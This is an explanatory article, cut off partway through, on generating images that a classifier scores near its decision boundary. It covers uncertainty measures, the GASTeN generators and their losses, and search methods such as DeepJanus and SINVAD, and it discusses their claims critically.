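# Generating inputs in a classifier's low-confidence regions to find cases that are hard for models and for people

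## What is a low-confidence region, and why generate inputs there?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that scores an image for each class on a fixed list. Its low-confidence region is the set of images for which it gives two or more classes nearly equal scores. Since about 2018, researchers in machine learning and software testing have used generative models and search algorithms to make new inputs in this region. They want to find out where a classifier goes wrong and to test the monitors meant to catch its mistakes. Much of the work uses small image collections, especially MNIST, a set of grey-scale pictures of handwritten digits. Researchers often also claim that the generated inputs are hard for people.

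A 3 and a 5 have much the same lower half, but the short stroke that joins the top bar to the bowl runs down the left side in a 5 and the right side in a 3. If the writer puts that stroke in the middle, or lets it fade, the picture could be either digit. In *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to tell these two digits apart. The weakest, which had a single filter, classified 92.53% of the images correctly. Suppose a network of this kind scores the in-between picture 0.52 for "5" and 0.48 for "3".

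### Reading the scores

The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into scores that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 1.28 for "5" and 1.20 for "3" give the scores of 0.52 and 0.48 above.

Confidence is the top score, here 0.52. The margin is the gap between the top two scores, here 0.04. Predictive entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how evenly the scores are spread. Here it is 0.52 × 0.943 + 0.48 × 1.059 = 0.999 bits. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) explains that entropy is zero when one class has the whole score and highest when all classes share it equally. The maximum for two classes is 1 bit, so the classifier is almost as uncertain as it can be about this picture.

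Confidence, margin and entropy carry the same information when there are only two classes, but with ten, two predictions can have the same confidence and different margins and entropies. Suppose a ten-digit classifier gives 0.48 to "5", 0.46 to "3" and 0.06 to "8". Its confidence is 0.48, its margin 0.02 and its entropy 1.27 bits. If it instead gives 0.48 to "5" and spreads the remaining 0.52 evenly over the nine other digits, its confidence is still 0.48, but its margin is 0.42 and its entropy 2.65 bits. Researchers who select images by entropy will therefore collect a different set from those who select by margin, even if both describe their images as low-confidence.

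A confidence of 0.52 can be read as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. Of a thousand pictures with confidence 0.52, it should get about 520 right. Many classifiers don't meet this standard. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared several generations of networks on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs. Older networks tended to be overconfident, as earlier studies had found, but ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the images, yet its confidence and accuracy differed by 9.4 percentage points on average. A low score from such a network may reflect its training more than anything in the picture.

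Temperature scaling, the usual fix for miscalibration, divides every logit by one number T before the softmax. In a two-class model, this doesn't move the point where the scores are equal, but it does change how many pictures count as low-confidence. A score falls between 0.4 and 0.6 when the two logits differ by less than T × ln 1.5, or about 0.41 T, so doubling T doubles that limit. The width of a low-confidence region therefore depends partly on calibration.

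A classifier's scores can be fitted to the single official label of each item or to the spread of answers that people gave. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, fitted T both ways and compared the results using the Brier score, here a squared error between the model's scores and the shares of people choosing each class. On CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human answers for each photograph of an object or animal, the two versions differed by only 0.002 to 0.003. On ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 judgements each, they differed by 0.045 to 0.134, although the largest differences come from a portion on which the models were right only 50 to 53% of the time. Matching people's answers took a higher temperature in all nine comparisons. So a score of 0.52 can accurately predict how often the classifier will be right without accurately predicting how people's answers would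 divide.

### The boundary belongs to the model, ambiguity to the picture

The decision boundary between "3" and "5" is the set of images to which the network gives both digits the same score. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) widens this to near-equal scores for testing, which is sensible because a generator will rarely produce an exact tie. Gomes and colleagues, for example, kept generated images that scored within 0.1 of 0.5.

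Retraining a network from different random starting weights will shift its decision boundary somewhat, even though the picture of the digit doesn't change. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) therefore defines ambiguity without reference to a classifier. Let P(c | x) be the probability that an input x belongs to class c in the process that produced the data. The input counts as truly ambiguous when at least two classes have a probability above zero, and as unambiguous when only one does.

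Taken literally, this standard is very loose, since even a scrawl that 999 in 1,000 writers would have meant as a 5 meets it. Weiss and colleagues used a stricter one when they built an ambiguous test set with their generator, AmbiGuess. They kept only images whose two label probabilities differed by at most 0.25, so the most uneven split allowed was 0.625 to 0.375. They also treat true ambiguity and ambiguity to people as equivalent wherever people know the subject perfectly. That assumption is reasonable for digits but much weaker for, say, medical scans. Because nobody can observe P(c | x) directly, people's answers have to be used in its place.

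The standard terms for this contrast are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data, and more examples of the same kind do not remove it. Valdenegro-Toro compares it to measuring a table with a ruler, where each reading is noisy however often one repeats the measurement. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has failed to learn, and it shrinks with more training data. His example is a network trained on a hundred dogs and a single cat, which gives cats low scores until it is trained on more of them. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that if we knew the exact split between classes for a picture, we would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, but aleatoric uncertainty would remain if the split were even.

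A single score near 0.5 does not show which kind is at work, but several networks trained on the same data can give a hint. Suppose ten networks all give the picture 0.5 for "5". The entropy of their average output is 1 bit, and so is the average of their individual entropies. Now suppose five of them give 0.95 for "5" and five give 0.95 for "3". The average output is again 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network on its own has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. The remaining 0.71 bits come from disagreement between the networks, and the usual formula assigns them to epistemic uncertainty:

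entropy of the average = average entropy (aleatoric) + disagreement (epistemic)

With limited data, this formula can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty further training would remove, as Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They also show that the literature uses both "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct quantities. They prefer to ask directly how much the uncertainty would fall with more data.

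The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the kind of input, so "irreducible" uncertainty is irreducible only for a given kind of input. A recording of the pen's movement would settle many cases where the finished picture could be a 3 or a 5. But adding a measurement can also make the model less certain. In an example from *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024), a second feature separates two overlapping classes but leaves more empty space between the training points, so aleatoric uncertainty falls and epistemic uncertainty rises.

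### What lands in the region

At least four kinds of input can get a low score, and they call for different responses.

The most obvious kind of low-confidence input is one that is truly ambiguous, such as a digit that looks halfway between two numbers. Informed people would disagree about which digit it is, and more training wouldn't make a single answer correct.

Other inputs are clear to people, but the network scores them badly. A clearly written 5 can lie on the boundary because the boundary is in the wrong place. Weiss and colleagues note that adding such clear cases to the training data should improve the classifier, but adding ambiguous ones may not.

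An input can also be unlike the training data and still have a correct class, such as a 5 in a handwriting style missing from the training set. Or it can be meaningless for the task, with no correct class, such as random noise or a blot. A photograph of a shoe is also meaningless for digit classification, even if a person can easily recognize the shoe. Some papers use "invalid" for anything far from the training data, including pictures that plainly belong to a class.

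Weiss and colleagues illustrate why the distinction matters with a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. The system should respond differently to three kinds of input, which a low confidence score alone does not distinguish. If a scan shows a type of implant that was rare in the training data, the system should pass it to a doctor, who will not mistake the implant for a tumour. If the scan is of a familiar kind but does not contain enough information to decide, the best available answer is a calibrated probability, which the patient can use to choose further tests. If the image is not an ultrasound scan at all, the system should refuse to answer.

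### Low confidence is not low density

A classifier's low-confidence region only partly overlaps with the low-density region, where the network has seen few training examples. Density here means how common inputs of a given kind are in the training data.

A network can assign near-certain confidence to inputs far from any training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks built from ReLU units, a very common family that computes piecewise linear functions. When almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually stays within a single linear piece, where the gap between the largest logit and the others grows linearly with the factor. As the gap grows, the softmax confidence approaches 1.

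Pixels have a minimum and a maximum value, so the theorem does not apply directly to real images, but the same paper also reports experiments on images. A network trained on MNIST had a mean confidence of 0.99 on digits, 0.82 on a set that adds handwritten letters, 0.65 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.46 on noise. Confidence fell, as it should, as the inputs looked less like digits. But when the researchers altered the noise to raise the network's confidence, the mean reached 1.00, and the pictures still looked nothing like digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, even unaltered noise got a higher mean confidence (0.83) than photographs of unfamiliar objects (0.76).

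A region can also be dense and still get low confidence scores. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) added many generated ambiguous digits to MNIST and trained on the mixture. Entropy then separated the ambiguous digits from the clear ones, but it took arbitrary values on pictures of clothing. They also measured density in the internal features of a network trained so that those features preserve distances between inputs. Density separated clothing from digits, but not ambiguous digits from clear ones. As they trained on larger shares of the data, density rose while entropy stayed roughly the same, as one would expect if the ambiguity is in the pictures.

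A generator that targets a classifier's high-entropy regions will not necessarily cover the whole outer edge of the training data. In a two-dimensional demonstration in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019), such a generator made points close to the data but missed parts of the edge, even after much tuning.

### Why ordinary test sets are not enough

Weiss and colleagues looked for ambiguous digits in the existing MNIST test set. They ranked its 10,000 images by the predictive entropy of an off-the-shelf classifier and went through the top 300 by hand. They judged 18 potentially ambiguous, and describe only a few of those as clearly so. Some of the other 282 were too malformed to be valid digits, and others were ordinary digits to which the classifier had failed to give a high score.

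The count of 18 ambiguous images is rough. The researchers judged the images themselves, without a panel of volunteers, and looked only at the 300 that one classifier was least sure about. A different classifier would have produced a different 300, and any ambiguous image classified with high confidence would have been missed. Even so, a better count seems unlikely to make the test set suitable for testing a supervisor, a monitor that flags inputs on which a classifier's answer should not be trusted. Eighteen images are 6% of the 300 and less than 0.2% of the whole test set, so a supervisor could miss all of them with almost no effect on its overall result. Each MNIST image also has only one official label, so even a perfect classifier's mark on an ambiguous image depends partly on luck.

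Hence the interest in making such inputs to order. Most methods start from one of three types of generative model.

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, a point in what is called the latent space, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that point. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. The decoder alone can then turn a new point into an image that was not in the training data. A point halfway between the cluster of 3s and the cluster of 5s may give an in-between digit, or something else if a third digit's cluster lies between them. Variational autoencoders, a popular variant, are trained so that the points follow a simple known distribution, which makes a randomly drawn point more likely to give a plausible image.

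A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator receives both real and generated images. Training rewards the discriminator for telling them apart and the generator for producing images that the discriminator classifies as real. Over many rounds, the generated images come to resemble the real ones. This basic design doesn't involve the classifier under test. Researchers have to add the classifier's scores to the generator's training objective, or search the generator's outputs afterwards, to reach the low-confidence region.

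A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program adds varying amounts of random noise to real images, and a network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and uses the network repeatedly to remove a little at a time until a clean image remains. Because the image forms gradually, guidance can adjust it at each step to serve a further goal, such as bringing a classifier's scores for "3" and "5" closer together.

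All of these models can produce images that a classifier scores near 0.5, but people may not find those images difficult. Gomes and colleagues write that generating inputs in areas of low confidence uncovers samples that "challenge both models and humans". They acknowledge that many borderline images are noise, with patterns the human eye cannot detect, and they limit the stronger claim to a well-selected subset. For their own images, they rely on visual inspection, which is not enough to support the claim. That would take evidence that people recognise the pictures as digits but disagree about which digit they show, and that they do so more often for pictures near the boundary than for ordinary ones.

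## How is a generator trained to produce inputs a classifier is unsure about?

Researchers train a GAN to produce low-confidence inputs by adding a term based on the classifier's score to the generator's loss, the number that training reduces. The loss is then lowest for pictures that pass for real and score close to 0.5.

Early versions of the idea were meant to help with labelling, because experts' time is expensive. In 2017, Zhu and Bento used a GAN to generate uncertain samples for experts to label. According to *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* (2023), the samples were poor and many had no distinguishable class, which made them hard to label. A 2018 proposal, *Sampling in low confidence area of a targeted model*, applied the idea to test data. People would still have to check and label the generated pictures, but they would work on ones that were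 hard for the target model. The results might also help to estimate how often the model errs in its low-confidence area. As the proposal acknowledges, this does not address wrong answers given with high confidence, nor does any later method that aims for a score of 0.5.

### How GASTeN works

In *GASTeN* (generative adversarial stress test networks), Cunha, Soares and colleagues (2023) built a full training method on this idea. The method starts from a trained two-class classifier, such as a network that separates 3s from 5s, and real images of those two classes.

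The first stage trains an ordinary GAN without the classifier. In the formulas below, G(z) is the picture the generator makes from random numbers z, and D is the discriminator's probability that a picture is real. De Jong (2024) reran the method in a master's thesis, *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Model Performance*, and used ten epochs (passes through the training data) for this stage. By the end of this stage, the generator already makes passable digits.

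The classifier comes in at the second stage, which took another forty epochs in de Jong's version. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. The generator makes a batch of pictures from random numbers.
2. The discriminator trains on these pictures and on real ones.
3. The classifier C scores the generated pictures. Its own weights stay fixed.
4. The training program adjusts the generator's weights to lower the combined loss.

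The combined loss is

L = L_GAN + α · |C(G(z)) − 0.5|

The generator's loss has two parts. The first, L_GAN, is the usual generator loss, −ln D(G(z)), which is small when the discriminator gives the picture a high probability of being real. The second is a weight α times the confusion distance, which is the gap between the classifier's score and 0.5. The confusion distance is 0.4 for a score of 0.9 or 0.1, and 0 for a score of 0.5.

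The value of α determines how strongly training favours ambiguity over realism. Suppose a picture scores 0.9 for "5" and the discriminator gives it an even chance of being real. Its GAN loss is 0.69, and with α at 25 the confusion distance adds 10, for a total of 10.69. A second picture scores exactly 0.5, but the discriminator gives it only a 5% chance of being real. Its total is 3.00, so training favours it even though it looks fake. With α at 1 the totals are 1.09 and 3.00, and training favours the first, more realistic picture. Cunha and colleagues found that values of 20 to 30 brought scores closest to 0.5, at some risk to realism.

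To adjust the generator in step 4, the program calculates how the score would change if each pixel changed, and how each pixel depends on the generator's weights. GASTeN therefore needs access to the classifier's internals and cannot be used unmodified with a commercial service that returns only scores.

GASTeN keeps the classifier fixed, unlike some older methods with a similar loss. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* describes a 2018 method by Lee and colleagues, whose loss includes a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how far the classifier's scores are from an even split. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (2020) uses a similar term to produce samples on an object classifier's decision boundary. With two classes and a score at distance d from 0.5, the divergence is −½ ln(1 − 4d²), or roughly 2d² when d is small, so it affects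 the generator in much the same way as the confusion distance. But both methods also train the classifier to give even scores to whatever the generator makes. This may help the classifier flag strange inputs, but it makes the methods unsuitable for examining a finished classifier, because the training moves the decision boundary.

### The Gaussian loss

Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues (2024), in *GASTeNv2*, replaced the confusion distance with a Gaussian loss. For a picture with score c, it is

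½ ln σ² + (c − 0.5)² / (2σ²)

Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of a bell curve centred on 0.5 with variance σ². The generator's total loss is L_GAN plus α times the whole expression.

Teixeira and colleagues tried variances of 0.01 and 0.005. With a variance of 0.01, the first term of the loss is half the logarithm of 0.01, or −2.30. The second term is the squared distance of the score from 0.5, divided by 0.02. For a score of 0.6, the squared distance is 0.01, so the second term is 0.50 and the loss is −1.80. For a score of 0.7, the squared distance is 0.04, so the second term is 2.00 and the loss is −0.30.

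| Score | Loss with σ² = 0.01 | Loss with σ² = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.30 | −2.65 |
| 0.6 | −1.80 | −1.65 |
| 0.7 | −0.30 | 1.35 |

The negative values do no harm because only differences in loss affect training. Moving a picture from 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the loss by 1.5 with the larger variance and by 3.0 with the smaller one. Halving the variance doubles the difference in loss between any two scores.

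Teixeira and colleagues fix σ² before training, so the term ½ ln σ² is the same for every picture and has no effect on the generator. The remaining term is the squared distance of the classifier's score from 0.5, multiplied by a weight of α/(2σ²). Setting α to 1 and σ² to 0.01 gives a weight of 50, and so does setting α to 0.5 and σ² to 0.005. From the same random start, these two settings would train the same generator. Both are among the six combinations the researchers tested, so they tried only five different weights, from 25 to 100. For all three of their classifiers on 5 against 3, the weight of 100 brought scores closest to 0.5. A larger weight might have brought them closer.

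(*GASTeNv2* prints the formula without the brackets that make α multiply the squared term. Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs*, include them. The remark in *GASTeNv2* that setting α to 0 removes the Gaussian constraint also makes sense only with the brackets.)

Teixeira and colleagues see an "adjustable tolerance" around the boundary as the main advantage of the Gaussian loss. A variance of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 0.1, from which they infer that 68.2% of scores will fall between 0.4 and 0.6. That would be true if the scores followed a bell curve, but the loss doesn't make them do so. Whatever the variance, the Gaussian loss is lowest when every picture scores exactly 0.5, and the actual spread depends on the balance between the squared term and the GAN loss. With a variance of 0.005, a bell curve would put 84% of scores between 0.4 and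 0.6, but the trained generators put 51 to 66% there, depending on the classifier.

The tolerance is adjustable only in that a heavier weight brings scores closer to 0.5, and α already did that in the original GASTeN. The logarithm in the Gaussian loss is useful in other applications, where a network predicts the variance as well as the mean, because it stops the network from lowering its loss by predicting a very large variance. Controlling the spread of GASTeN's scores directly would require a loss that compares the scores of a whole batch with the desired distribution.

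Squaring the distance makes the correction stronger for confidently classified pictures and weaker near the boundary. With the original loss and α at 25, the slope of the loss against the score is 25 everywhere except at the tie. With the Gaussian loss at its heaviest tested weight, the slope is 2 at a score of 0.51, 20 at 0.6 and 80 at 0.9. This could help with accurate classifiers, whose scores, when close to 0 or 1, barely respond to small changes in a picture.

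### Realism against closeness to the boundary

Cunha and colleagues measured how close the classifier's scores were to 0.5 with the average confusion distance (ACD), the mean confusion distance over all generated pictures. The ACD is 0 if every score is 0.5, 0.25 if the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.5 if every score is 0 or 1.

For realism, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones. A program passes both sets through Inception v3, a network trained on photographs, and records the mean μ and covariance Σ of its internal features. With r for real and g for generated,

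FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Lower values mean more similar sets. FID applies to a whole set, so it cannot pick out the bad pictures in it. It also isn't a pure measure of quality here. A collection of well-drawn digits halfway between 3 and 5 would differ from a collection of ordinary 3s and 5s, and its FID should be somewhat higher for that reason alone.

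Teixeira and colleagues trained generators against three small networks with one, two and four filters, which classified 91.85%, 94.37% and 96.32% of 3s and 5s correctly. *GASTeNv2* also returned to the convolutional layers of the standard GAN design, where Cunha and colleagues had used fully connected layers at the start of the generator and the end of the discriminator. For each classifier, Teixeira and colleagues took the settings with the lowest ACD and generated 10,000 pictures.

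| Architecture and loss | Filters in classifier | Pictures scoring 0.4 to 0.6 | FID, all pictures | FID, pictures scoring 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, confusion distance | 1 | 2,620 | 5.84 | 9.21 |
| Old, confusion distance | 2 | 2,021 | 7.82 | not computed |
| Old, confusion distance | 4 | 1,579 | 11.82 | not computed |
| New, confusion distance | 1 | 6,756 | 20.54 | 20.10 |
| New, confusion distance | 2 | 4,777 | 20.68 | 20.37 |
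| New, confusion distance | 4 | 4,595 | 24.72 | 24.09 |
| New, Gaussian | 1 | 6,613 | 26.61 | 26.14 |
| New, Gaussian | 2 | 5,482 | 28.64 | 28.56 |
| New, Gaussian | 4 | 5,074 | 32.77 | 32.18 |

For the four-filter classifier, the old architecture put 16% of its pictures in the 0.4 to 0.6 band, less than the 20% expected from an even spread of scores. The new architecture raised the share to 46%, but FID also rose, from about 12 to 25. Switching to the Gaussian loss put 479 more pictures in the band and raised FID by eight more points. With the one-filter classifier, the Gaussian loss slightly reduced the number in the band. Teixeira and colleagues say that the Gaussian loss doesn't immediately outperform the confusion distance, but they prefer it because its variance is adjustable.

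The case for the new architecture rests largely on the number of pictures in the band, and on their FID staying the same. But a trained generator can make more pictures with very little computation, so the quality of the pictures in the band should count for more than their share of the total. Only the one-filter classifier allows this comparison, and there the old architecture did better, with an FID of 9.21 against 20.10. To get 6,756 such pictures, one could generate about 26,000 with the old architecture and discard the rest. The other two values are missing because the FID calculation needed at least 2,048 pictures. The two-filter case was 27 short, which a larger batch would have fixed.

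The counts are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of at most 62 pictures. Repeatedly drawing 10,000 pictures from one generator would give a standard deviation of about 50 by chance. The runs were therefore probably repeated draws from one generator, so their spread is little help in estimating how much the results would change if someone trained the generator again.

Gomes and colleagues tested the original GASTeN, with α at 25, on five pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with three classifiers for each pair. They generated 15,000 pictures for each of the 15 classifiers and kept those scoring within 0.1 of the boundary. This removed 86% of the pictures on average and raised FID by about 250 points, which they took as a sign that GASTeN is inefficient at producing pictures near the boundary. One of the classifiers was the one-filter network for 3s and 5s. Teixeira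 and colleagues had used the same design and saw FID rise by only 3.4 points after filtering, but Gomes and colleagues found that the low-confidence pictures for this classifier were unrealistic, although the full set was realistic. Gomes and colleagues set α to 25 and trained for 10 epochs, while Teixeira and colleagues set it to 20 and trained for 40, and either difference could explain the different results.

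Small sample sizes may also explain part of the 250 points, because FID tends to come out too high for small samples. Fourteen percent of 15,000 is 2,100 pictures, so some of the 15 cases probably had fewer than 2,048.

De Jong looked for settings that would improve both measures. For 8 against 0, the original paper's settings gave an FID of 12.71 and an ACD of 0.42, so a typical picture scored about 0.92 or 0.08. An automated search, with 20 hours of computing for the first stage and 80 for the second, lowered these to 10.12 and 0.34. One setting lowered the ACD further, to 0.29, but its FID was 29.73. De Jong found added noise in pictures with an ACD of about 0.25.

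The generator can easily reduce this loss by adding noise. The program adjusts the generator according to how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's score, and a faint pattern over many pixels can move the score to 0.5 without making a 0 look any more like an 8. Only the discriminator's part of the loss penalizes such a pattern, and a large α can outweigh that penalty. Cunha and colleagues report confirming by manual inspection that some of their pictures were confusing to people, but this could be true even if there were only a few good examples among many noisy ones.

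### Mode collapse

GANs are also prone to mode collapse, in which the generator makes nearly the same picture whatever random numbers it receives. The generator's loss is an average over single pictures, so no term in it directly rewards variety. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator can learn to reject the repeated picture, which forces the generator to change. In GASTeN, a repeated picture that the classifier scores at 0.5 still has a confusion distance of zero, which can offset a poor GAN loss if α is large.

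ACD cannot detect collapse, since 10,000 copies of one picture that the classifier rates as equally likely to be either digit would have a perfect ACD of 0. FID should be high for such a set because the copies lack the variety of real digits. Teixeira and colleagues checked for collapse by eye and found it in two of 36 training runs with the old architecture and none of 108 runs with the new one. Both collapses occurred when the classifier was separating 7s from 1s and α was 30. They suggest that the variance setting helps to avoid collapse, but the new architecture did not collapse with the old loss either, so the change in architecture more likely explains the difference.

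Partial collapse is harder to detect. A generator might make thousands of different 5s whose connecting stroke fades out, but never one whose stroke is in the middle. The pictures would look varied, and both ACD and FID might be acceptable, but a tester would see examples from only one part of the boundary.

### Two classes and small pictures

GASTeN works with two classes because its target is a single number. With ten digits, a score of 0.5 for "5" need not mean that another digit scores equally high. One solution is to treat each pair of digits separately, but ten digits make 45 pairs, and each pair needs its own two-class classifier and generator. If a classifier is retrained, its generator also has to be trained further.

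In *Interpretable Generative Stress Testing*, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues instead set a target for the classifier's full list of scores, such as 0.5 for golden retriever, 0.5 for Labrador and zero for every other breed. They combine this target with a diffusion model rather than a GAN.

The pictures in the GASTeN experiments are also small and grey, at 28 by 28 pixels. AmbiGAN, the group's later GAN, replaces the single classifier with the average of fifty and handles chest X-rays at 128 by 128 pixels, though still with two classes. De Jong expects trouble with more varied subjects at any picture size. It is easy to imagine a picture between a 7 and a 1 because they share most of their shape, but much less clear what a picture between a car and a plane should look like.

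The classifiers in *GASTeNv2* also made the task easier, because they had at most four filters in their first layer and had trained for a single epoch. Even among these classifiers, the number of pictures in the band fell as accuracy rose, with both architectures and both losses. The task would probably be harder still with a fully trained network, which gives nearly every digit a score close to 0 or 1.

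## How do search methods find inputs at the decision boundary?

GASTeN changes a generator's weights until the classifier scores many of its pictures near 0.5. Search methods leave the generator unchanged and look for individual pictures by changing the latent code that the generator turns into a picture. Some use no generator and instead change an explicit description of the input, such as the curves that make up a digit. Most of these methods create a candidate picture and use the classifier's output to choose the next one.

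### Binary search between two pictures

Suppose a classifier labels one picture "1" and another "2". Its scores change continuously as a program blends one picture into the other, so the scores for "1" and "2" must be equal somewhere along the way. Binary search finds such a point by repeatedly averaging the two pictures pixel by pixel and classifying the result. Each average replaces whichever picture has the same label. After ten rounds, the two pictures are about a thousandth as far apart as they were at the start.

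Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, stopped the search when the scores for the two classes differed by less than 0.0001, and counted it as a failure if an average fell into a third class. With randomly paired training pictures of 1s and 2s, the search succeeded for 79.33% of pairs on one MNIST network and 48.48% on another. With cars and birds from CIFAR-10, the success rate was 12.06% on a ResNet classifier. Even successful searches produced poor pictures, because averaging pixels lays one object over the other.

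DeepDIG prepares a better pair of pictures before the search begins. It trains an autoencoder on pictures of 1s with a loss that adds the squared difference between input and output to a penalty, weighted by 0.8, that is large unless the classifier labels the output "2". The result is a slightly altered 1 that the classifier labels "2". A second autoencoder then alters this picture just enough for the classifier to label it "1" again. The two altered pictures look alike but lie on opposite sides of the boundary, so a binary search between them rarely runs into a third class. The success rate rose to 98.66% and 99.19% on the two MNIST networks and to 70.60% on the ResNet.

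But both pictures in the pair began as the same 1, so an image that the classifier scores equally as "1" and "2" doesn't have to look like something between the two digits. Karimi and colleagues judged by eye that DeepDIG's borderline digits were indistinguishable from real ones. If that is right, many of them are clear digits that the classifier handles badly. That is useful to know, but it doesn't make them hard for people.

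A program can also blend the codes of two pictures and decode the mixture. In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) showed that blending the pixels of two digits superimposed them, while blending their autoencoder codes gave fairly plausible shapes in between. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) ran a binary search on the mixing weight to look for the smallest change that gives the picture a new class. They also tried moving a single code towards the generator's average code in fixed steps until the class changed. On Fashion-MNIST, this simpler search needed 93 starting codes to produce 25 boundary pictures, while mixing unaltered codes needed 431. On MNIST the two were about equal, at 499 and 504. However, fixed steps can overshoot, so a picture whose class has just changed may already be well past the point where the two classes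 tie.

LATTE, a method from Duan, Dwyer and Yang's *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), takes only one step. It moves a picture's code a set distance towards the code of a random picture from another class, then replaces the result with the nearest entries in a learned codebook, which helps to keep the decoded picture plausible. The classifier is run only on the finished picture, so each test takes little compute, but how close the picture lands to the boundary depends on chance.

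### DeepJanus and pairs that straddle the boundary

In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) look for pairs of similar inputs where a system handles one correctly and the other wrongly. Their tool, DeepJanus, traces an MNIST digit as a chain of Bézier curves, each with a start point, an end point and control points that set its bend. It moves one of these points at random and redraws the digit at 28 by 28 pixels. The strokes stay smooth, but enough changes can turn a digit into a meaningless squiggle.

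DeepJanus is an evolutionary search, so it keeps a population of candidates, alters them at random and carries the best into the next generation. Each candidate is a pair of pictures that starts as a correctly classified digit and a slightly altered copy. For each picture, DeepJanus takes the score of the correct digit minus the highest score of any other digit. This difference is positive if the classifier is right and negative if it is wrong. The search minimises the product of the two differences, treating any product of zero or less as −1.

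A pair with differences of 0.6 and 0.2 has a product of 0.12. If the second picture's difference drops to −0.1, the pair straddles the boundary and gets the best possible value, −1. If both pictures cross the boundary, with differences of −0.6 and −0.2, the product is 0.12 again. The rule therefore steers the search toward the boundary from either side.

A second objective rewards pairs whose members are close to each other but far from the pairs already in an archive. A new pair enters the archive if it is far enough from its nearest neighbour there. Otherwise, it can only replace that neighbour, and only if its members are closer together than the neighbour's. Riccio and Tonella added the reward for distance from the archive because early runs covered only a tiny part of the boundary.

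DeepJanus assigns −1 to a pair of pictures whether the misclassified one is wrong by 0.01 or by 0.9. It therefore does not aim for equal class scores, and it locates the boundary only to within the distance between the two pictures.

The boundary a search finds depends on the classifier. Riccio and Tonella trained the same network well, to 99.11% accuracy, and badly, to 84.34%. They measured how far the misclassified 5s were from a 5 in a computer font that resembles handwriting. The mean pixel distance was 10.60 for the good classifier and 10.33 for the bad one, a difference that was small but consistent over ten runs. In a test with all ten digits, online workers gave the original label to 82 of 90 pictures from the bad classifier's boundary and 69 of 90 from the good one's. Only one worker rated each picture, so the test did not measure whether people would disagree about it.

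The same search works on any input that a few adjustable points can describe. For a simulated self-driving car, DeepJanus changed the curve of the road. Of the 142 roads at the better driving system's boundary, 141 had bends too sharp for American highway guidelines, compared with 173 of the 229 at the worse system's boundary.

### SINVAD and evolution in a latent space

SINVAD searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, which a program can learn from example pictures. This avoids the need to describe images as curves, which would be hard for photographs of birds. For MNIST, Kang and colleagues represented each digit as a code of 400 numbers. SINVAD encodes a real digit, adds random noise to copies of the code to make a starting population, and decodes each copy. It then evolves the codes by joining part of one to part of another and adding a little more noise.

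The value that SINVAD minimises is

- infinite, if the picture still has its original class
- the distance between its code and the original's, if the class has changed

This rule uses no scores, yet it pushes the search towards the boundary. Suppose a picture that began as a 4 now lies well inside the region the classifier labels "9". Moving its code slightly back towards the original would shorten the distance without changing the class, so a better candidate exists. This stops being true only at the boundary, though a limited search may end before it gets there. Until some candidate changes class, every value is infinite, so there is nothing to guide the search.

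To check the results, Kang and colleagues classified 10,000 evolved pictures repeatedly while switching off random parts of the network. The predictions had an average spread of 0.75, compared with 0.14 for ordinary MNIST test pictures. They take this as a sign that the evolved pictures are near the boundary. This evidence is indirect, because strange pictures far from the training data could also get unstable predictions. The gap between the top two scores would have been a more direct measure.

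### How Mimicry works

SINVAD accepts any new class. Mimicry, the tool described in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, chooses a boundary to aim for. It uses a StyleGAN, a type of GAN that first turns random numbers into a code with a separate part for each layer of the generator. In the version used for most of the experiments, the first parts control overall shape, the middle ones texture and finer structure, and the last ones mostly colour. The search runs as follows:

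1. The StyleGAN makes a picture of a chosen class, say a 5. If the classifier does not label it "5", the program draws another.
2. The program finds the class with the second-highest score, say "6", and the StyleGAN makes a picture of a 6.
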